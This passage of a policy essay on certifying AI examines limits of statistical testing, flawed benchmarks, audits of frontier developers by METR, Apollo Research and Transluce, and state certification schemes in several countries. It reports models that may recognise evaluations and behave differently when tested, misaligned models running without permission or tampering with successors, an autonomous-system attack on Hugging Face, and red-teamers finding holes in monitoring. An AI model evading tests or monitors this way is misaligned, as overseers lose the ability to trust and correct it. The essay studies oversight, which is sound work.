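The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the robot's makers have 3,000 video clips of people reaching towards the arm, filmed in 30 sessions, each with one worker and the same lighting. If the network tends to get all the clips in a session right or all of them wrong, the makers have closer to 30 trials than 3,000. Thirty successes support a limit of about 1 in 10 on the failure rate.

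It also assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. If the robot's maker updates the network every week, it would need nearly 180,000 arms running around the clock to collect 30 million hours on one version before replacing it. Statisticians can carry evidence over from an old version to a new one by assuming that the change was an improvement. That is reasonable for a small repair to ordinary code, but TR 5469 warns that training data added to a neural network to reduce one risk can undo the protection against others.

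The conditions of use must also stay the same. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The old records contain no such combination. If it occurs now and then in the new application, the software will fail, even though the inputs are otherwise the same. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

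An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing the inputs. Suppose the network overlooks a person only if her jacket has a certain pattern, which one worker in ten million wears. Random testing will almost certainly miss this. Somebody who discovers the pattern can make the network fail every time, so the measured failure rate does not indicate the danger.

#### Recognising a failure

Finally, the calculations are valid only if testers detect every failure and raise no false alarms. This can be difficult even with complete records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a driverless car's plans. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking,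 and their answer depends on the model they use.

In practice, many records show only that the monitor was wrong, not how. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with four errors: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If only 200 of those moments were dangerous, the monitor missed 1 danger in 100, even though its overall error rate was 1 in 12,500. They show mathematically that assessors who work from records without this detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

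### What tests of AI systems have found

Real tests of AI show why testing is worth doing and how much depends on the tester. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assesses a facial emotion recognition system using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The system was part of an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The team rebuilt the original model and assessed it before and after improving it, covering two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

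The original model chose the right emotion out of four 54% of the time, which had looked acceptable. Technical testing then showed that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, close to the 25% it would have had by giving all four emotions equal probability. An auditor who read only the documentation would have missed this.

The improved model had about 300,000 adjustable parameters instead of 1,700, and more varied training data. Its results were:

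| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.6% |

The team concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions, since its accuracy exceeded a 60% minimum and the gaps between demographic groups were acceptable. An outside assessor might have hesitated, because the model was wrong more often than right about people over 70. The team acknowledged this limitation but left it, as they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses.

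The rise in confidence may also be a problem. If both figures come from the same images, the model is now about ten points more confident than it is accurate. TR 5469 warns about classifiers that fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence, and a robot arm that relied on such a network would get no signal that the network might be wrong. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed their own system. Their study is good evidence that testing finds faults, but it can't show whether another assessor would have passed the model.

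#### Faulty tests

Public benchmarks for AI also have flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a set of tasks from real software projects that developers have long used to compare the coding ability of AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the tasks during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such results could not support a reliability claim under Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, because tasks a model has already seen are not a fair sample of its future work, and tests that reject correct solutions count them as failures.

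The most capable models may recognise that they are being tested, a problem functional-safety engineers have rarely had to consider. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. But if it did, good results would not carry over to ordinary use, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help. Ladkin and Littlewood's maintenance mode is a similar problem, except that the unusual behaviour appears only after the assessors have finished.

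### Reducing what has to be proved

Engineers knew about most of these limits long before machine learning. They design systems to tolerate faults in a complicated component, and seldom try to prove that the component is almost perfect.

One way is to restrict the use. The robot's maker can limit its claim to indoor warehouses with a fixed lighting level and workers in uniform. The testers then have fewer situations to cover, and can check whether the test data include enough variations of each known hazard, such as gloved hands or a crouching worker. The maker must also make sure that customers respect the limits, because a restriction stated only in the manual is the weakest form of protection in Guide 51.

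Another is to add a simpler protective system. The warehouse could install a light curtain, which stops the arm when something breaks one of its beams. If the network misses 1 person in 100 and the light curtain fails 1 time in 1,000, both will fail about 1 time in 100,000 if their failures are independent. Dust that blocks the camera might also block the curtain's sensors, so the engineers have to look for shared causes. If the light curtain can provide all the required protection, the neural network moves from level A to level C, and the certifier can concentrate on a device that existing standards cover well.

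This is the engineers' best answer, and certifiers should insist on it wherever it works. It works for the arm because switching off the power is safe and a row of beams is enough to detect a hand. A car on a motorway can't safely switch itself off. TR 5469 notes that a crude limit can also make the AI useless, because the combined system ends up behaving like the limiter. Many AI products also have no simple check. Nobody has a short, reliable rule for identifying an unfairly ranked applicant, and an employer who had one would have little need for the ranking tool. Restricting use is equally hard for a general-purpose chatbot, because customers pay to be able to ask it anything.

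Engineers can also keep collecting evidence after release. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company first releases a few driverless cars for a limited period. If they run safely, the results justify a somewhat larger or longer release, and the process repeats. This keeps the early risk small, although other road users bear it without having agreed to. The method also depends on noticing failures, and collisions are much easier to notice than unfair rankings.

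### How to find out whether the certificates work

Engineers could test their argument for certifying on engineering evidence by giving several certification bodies the same robot arm and the same safety case, keeping the assessors from consulting one another, and comparing the verdicts. They should also compare the reasons, because assessors who all reject the arm for different reasons have not really agreed. If some assessors put the network in Class II and others in Class III, the certificate depends on who assessed the product as well as on the product itself.

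The other way is to compare certified failure rates with failures in use. Certificates would have to state a rate, and operators would have to report running hours and dangerous failures, including those that hurt nobody. A thousand arms running around the clock complete about 8.8 million hours a year, so at the SIL 3 limit the fleet should average slightly less than one dangerous failure a year. If the certified rate were correct, four in one year would happen only about 1% of the time. The fleet would have to run for almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure to confirm the rate, but failures could reveal a badly wrong rate within months.

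## The case for specialist auditors of frontier developers

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a system in one kind of use, but general-purpose AI models change often and have many uses. Suppose the software company rebuilds its ranking tool on a model rented from a frontier developer. Other customers use the same model to write code, answer medical questions and run agents. Neither an audit of the software company nor a test of the tool would show how the developer trained the model, how the developer's own staff use it or how well the developer protects it from theft.

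Supporters of specialist auditing want experts to examine the developer itself, with access to its confidential records, unreleased models and staff. The auditors would publish an opinion on which of the developer's safety claims are justified and how strong the evidence is. Supporters care more about the published reasoning than about a pass mark, because nobody has agreed what the pass mark for a frontier model should be.

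### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and during that time a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could start running without permission inside the company or tamper with its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs. Evaluators also need deeper access because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

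Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives the example of a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to assess companies instead of individual models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked with four developers. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while it reasons), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and a public one after the companies had approved what it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically,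 whether or not a company is about to release a model.

### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for such audits. They count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal
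- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The company's own policies are a weak criterion, as they are under ISO/IEC 42001. Best practice is a better one, but the field is so new that the auditor largely has to work out what it is.

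Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. An auditor could sample agent sessions from the computing logs and check that each appears in the monitoring records. An inventory of the company's hardware might reveal servers that the monitoring doesn't cover. Interviews would show who receives the alarms at night and whether that person can stop an agent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine evidence about software, hardware and governance in this way, because a sound result for one part can hide a failure in another.

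According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a number of vulnerabilities. A certifier who only read the two companies' monitoring policies would probably have missed them.

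#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
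| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor no longer has to trust that the company is honest | Ruling out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

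A buyer could easily confuse assurance levels with integrity levels, which limit how often a system may fail dangerously. A higher assurance level means only that the auditor had to take less on trust, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels, which could include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

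Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being met. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

#### Safeguards

The plan also includes rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Its board would receive the full report, regulators would receive it in some cases, and the public might get a redacted version.

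Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. This body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

Several contributors to the plan work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the evaluator Transluce, that would benefit if developers adopted it. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal for an auditor of auditors, the part of the plan most likely to cause those organisations trouble.

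### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work. It doesn't set out how safe a model must be, and an evaluator could follow it in full and still choose a poor test.

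It also isn't a standard in the sense that ISO/IEC 42001 is, because no recognised standards body approved it. Evaluators wrote it for other evaluators, and following it is voluntary.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, applies similar ideas to evaluators who work inside a developer. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and be open about its methods and access. The signatories also want each developer to admit several evaluator organisations and let them disagree publicly.

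The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has repeatedly criticised AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves his family's AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a company's competitor from controlling its evaluator, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

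The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. A company might not invite back an evaluator that writes a harsh report, and no disclosure form can change that as long as the company chooses its evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has given an outside evaluator the most access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy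 Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Five days later METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought, based partly on examples it could not publish, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

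METR had reached a similar verdict before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

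These reviews are good evidence for preferring opinions to pass-or-fail results. "The risk is probably low, but the company hasn't shown it" is a useful finding that a certificate can't convey. If METR could only have passed or failed the risk report, a pass would have hidden the weak evidence, and a fail would have suggested a danger that METR did not believe in.

#### The redacted evidence

Another METR study shows what can be lost through redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated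 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

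The reason for the redactions may well be sincere, and a leak of such material could do harm. But they remove most of the key evidence, and are narrow only in that they leave the conclusions alone. Readers learn what METR thinks and how much was removed, but they can't check its reasoning.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

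| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a separate assessment of monitoring is planned |
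| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI declined and to document its working conditions using AEF-1.

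Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights to explain the limits on its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

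Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not employee-like. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless OpenAI joins the discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

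The most damaging restriction may be the one in Transluce's agreement that forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. The main argument for putting assessors inside a company is that serious risks can arise before release, but the public won't see the results for the models that could cause them. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps if the committee acts on them, but if it doesn't, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it should have acted.

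OpenAI has reason to be careful with access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with keys to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

### Giving private auditors legal standing

All these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company can still choose its auditor and set the terms.

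Under one proposal, the state would approve private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers. The state would set the required outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the bodies would work out how to test for it. They could revise their methods faster than a legislature could amend a law, and the state could withdraw its approval from any body that was too lax.

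California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took this approach. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate the private bodies. A certified developer could have used its certificate in its defence if sued over an injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. It would also have made careless certification more harmful, since an injured person might lose a lawsuit because of it.

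Interest has since moved towards compulsory audits. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want them, though lawmakers "are still learning about the pitfalls".

The dispute in Washington is partly about who may call themselves an evaluator. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

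If evaluators did not need licences, a developer could meet a legal duty by hiring the most agreeable one. But a licensing office would need criteria for competence that hardly exist yet, and strict criteria could limit the market to the few organisations that already work with the developers. A provisional licence that the state could revoke after poor work would be a reasonable compromise. Someone would have to check the evaluators' work, much as Brundage and colleagues' auditor of auditors would.

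The EU faces the same problem. Its AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need to assess general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Certificates backed by insurers

Insurers could give a private certificate some weight without any new law. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents that covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check agent providers against these requirements, and the company arranges insurance for those that qualify. If the ranking tool's agent emailed the wrong applicants, a policy might cover part of the loss.

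Supporters of this model argue that an insurer has money at stake because it must pay the claims if it covers unreliable agents, whereas an ordinary certifier keeps its fee even if the product fails.

However, the company both wrote the requirements and earns money from the insurance, so very strict requirements would drive away customers and very loose ones would lead to claims. Insurance also makes a company careful only about losses that somebody can claim for. If an applicant never learns that an agent treated her unfairly, she can't make a claim and the insurer pays nothing. The damage from a catastrophe, meanwhile, would far exceed any policy's limit. AIUC-1 may therefore work fairly well for ordinary business failures, but it can't replace an audit of a frontier developer. Two of the company's staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments require the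 frontier developers they buy from to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

### By what authority does the auditor speak?

Accreditation bodies check the competence of accredited certifiers, and states designate notified bodies. METR instead relies on its contract with Anthropic and its reputation. Anthropic has likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, quoting METR's disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

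METR's record partly answers the criticism that it is too close to Anthropic, since an evaluator anxious to please the company would hardly have called its risk report far from adequate. The criticism that METR lacks authority still holds, because it can publish a damaging opinion but can't make Anthropic change anything or grant access for the next review.

The lack of agreed criteria is just as serious. METR and Anthropic agree that the risk was "low", but no standard defines how low a risk of catastrophe has to be, or how much evidence is needed to show that it is that low. Another evaluator could study the same records and reasonably disagree. Because METR has no specified requirements to check against, its reviews are better understood as expert opinions than as certificates.

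Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of this. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. For now, she wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Developers could then copy methods that work elsewhere, outside scientists could challenge them, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. Shared technical standards and their uniform enforcement would come later.

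This is a good reply to the complaint about missing criteria. A committee that set a threshold today would have little evidence to base it on, and developers might train their models just to meet it. But the reply depends on companies publishing their evidence. If they redact most of the important parts, other scientists can't learn from them, and practice may continue for years without producing a standard. Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted reports could reduce the damage, though competing developers still couldn't learn from one another.

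Developers could also have separate evaluators judge the same evidence, as with the robot arm, to find out how much an opinion depends on the evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI already has four assessors, but it has given them largely different questions.

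## The case for the state as certifier

METR can publish a harsh opinion of Anthropic's safety work, but it needs Anthropic's permission to review that work again. A public authority acting under a law can demand records, inspect offices and stop sales without the company's permission, and can fine a company that refuses to comply. Supporters of state certification want the body with these powers to also judge whether AI systems are safe.

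Supporters of state certification argue mainly that most of the people at risk are not the certifier's customers. An applicant whom the ranking tool treats unfairly can't dismiss the software company's auditor, but she can vote, complain to a minister or challenge an official decision in court. Guide 51 leaves open who decides what risk is tolerable, and a legislature has a better claim to decide this than a company's managers. A company can also replace a private certifier it dislikes, which it couldn't do if the state were the certifier.

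Supporters add that a public authority is accountable for its errors. This accountability is usually political, because governments tend to limit lawsuits over their regulators' judgements. People injured by a dangerous product may therefore get no compensation from the state, even if a minister loses her job over it.

The most direct state certifier described here is American. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) uses documents from 2017 to 2024 to contrast China's state-centred approach with a market-driven one in the United States, a contrast that is therefore too simple for certification.

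### The FDA decides for itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can't sell most moderate-risk devices until the FDA has cleared them.

Section 510(k) of the Act sets out the usual procedure. The company names a similar device that is already legally on sale and submits evidence that its own is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective. FDA staff examine the evidence, ask for more if they need it, and decide. A new type of device that has no comparable predecessor can go through the De Novo procedure. The riskiest devices need full approval.

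In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, without a specialist interpreting them. The company had set minimum results before running a trial with 900 patients. The software had to detect more than 85% of the patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved about 87% and 90%, which the FDA judged sufficient.

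Clearance under section 510(k) is weaker evidence because it depends on comparing a new device with an earlier one. If each device is only roughly equivalent to the one before, the tenth may have little in common with the first. Retraining is less of a problem than it used to be because, since 2022, the Act has let companies submit a plan for future changes. A company that keeps to an authorised plan doesn't need a new clearance for each update.

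The FDA regulates medical products, so it has no authority over the ranking tool. No other federal agency clears recruitment software before sale.

### China: assessment and filing before release

China's rules for generative AI cover many more products than the FDA's, but companies do most of the assessment themselves. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical document, available in English as ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers are to assess their own services and submit the report when they file. In practice the filing works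 much like a licence, since providers wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch.

The ranking tool is sold to employers and generates no content, so it probably falls outside these rules. If the software company added a chatbot that gave career advice to the public, it would probably have to file.

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). Four standards for generative AI took effect in 2025, and only the one on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). The basic safety standard, GB/T 45654, is recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to satisfy the regulator.

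#### A standard with pass marks

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of GB/T 45654 by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the standard differs greatly from the ISO standards by setting numerical limits. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. A provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from that source contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

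An annex describes how to test the answers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state or promotion of violence | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
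| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the rest as it chooses. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and beliefs. A model that refused to discuss anything sensitive would fail part of the test.

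The 90% rule, like any average, can hide complete failure on one risk. A chatbot could give discriminatory answers to all 50 questions on age discrimination, answer the other 1,950 perfectly, and still pass with 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

Under the standard, the provider should run another in-house assessment after an important update. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

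#### Accreditation and certification in China

The state also oversees ordinary certification. The Certification and Accreditation Administration, part of China's market regulator, supervises certification bodies, and the national accreditation service, CNAS, accredits them. The market regulator and the national standards authority jointly issued GB/T 45654. A state certification centre (CCRC), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies that have to pass the standard's test, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped to draft it.

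### South Korea: voluntary certificates with state backing

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, supports certificates that other organisations issue. Its Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). According to Pháp luật và Phát triển's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary on a Vietnamese justice ministry portal, the article lets the science ministry publish guidelines, fund research and equipment, train specialists and help smaller companies pay for certification. Providers of high-impact AI must also try to get certified before launch, and state agencies that use such AI must consider certified products first.

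CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines high-impact AI as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in one of several listed areas, including employment and loan assessments. The ranking tool would probably count as high-impact. The software company would have to check whether it does, and could ask the ministry to confirm the result. Confirmation would establish which duties apply, but not whether the tool is safe.

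Those duties apply with or without a certificate. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists a risk management plan, explanations of results, user protection, human oversight and records of safety measures. The ministry can inspect a company's premises and order it to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, a negligible sum for a large developer. The ministry also planned to postpone most investigations and fines for at least a year from 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration. So the state can compel evidence, as supporters of this view want, but it has chosen to use that power sparingly at first.

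#### Who certifies

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) awards a reliability mark called CAT. In May 2026 it gave its first certificate for AI governance to the provincial government of Gyeonggi, as DigitalToday reported. TTA examined decision-making, data use, organisational culture, compliance and risk management, using ISO/IEC 38507 as its criteria. That standard contains only guidance, so TTA must have supplied some of the criteria itself.

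Korean buyers may have trouble telling the state's purchasing preferences apart. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft decree that was due to take effect on 21 July 2026. Under the decree, an industry association would confirm that a product uses AI, and public buyers would then give that product priority. The ranking tool could qualify even if it ranked people badly. Article 30 gives a separate priority to certified high-impact AI, and only that priority relates to safety.

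The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objects that the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight. For example, the draft decree would apply certain safety duties to the largest systems only if they used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training and met criteria published by the ministry, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). Computing power is easy to measure, but smaller models can be dangerous too. They would escape these duties because the ministry's criteria can only exempt harmless models above the threshold.

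### Singapore: building a supply of testers

Singapore's government wrote a testing framework and now wants to accredit the companies that do the testing. The framework, AI Verify, dates from 2022 and is voluntary. Companies can use it to check their own systems against principles such as fairness, robustness and human oversight, but the framework sets no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation, which manages it, is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The Foundation has more than 120 members, including AWS and Dell, TechNode Global reported.

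In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 16 specialist testing companies with 17 organisations already using generative AI, according to IMDA. They tested whole applications, not just the models inside them. This matters because a model that is harmless in a shopping assistant may be dangerous in a hospital, where a wrong summary could affect a patient's treatment.

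The pilot's results, published in May 2025, were mostly about how to test:

- Testers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.
- Testers often had to use a language model to judge another model's answers, but the judge needed careful design and checking against human judgements.
- In some situations, cheaper and simpler methods than a language model worked.

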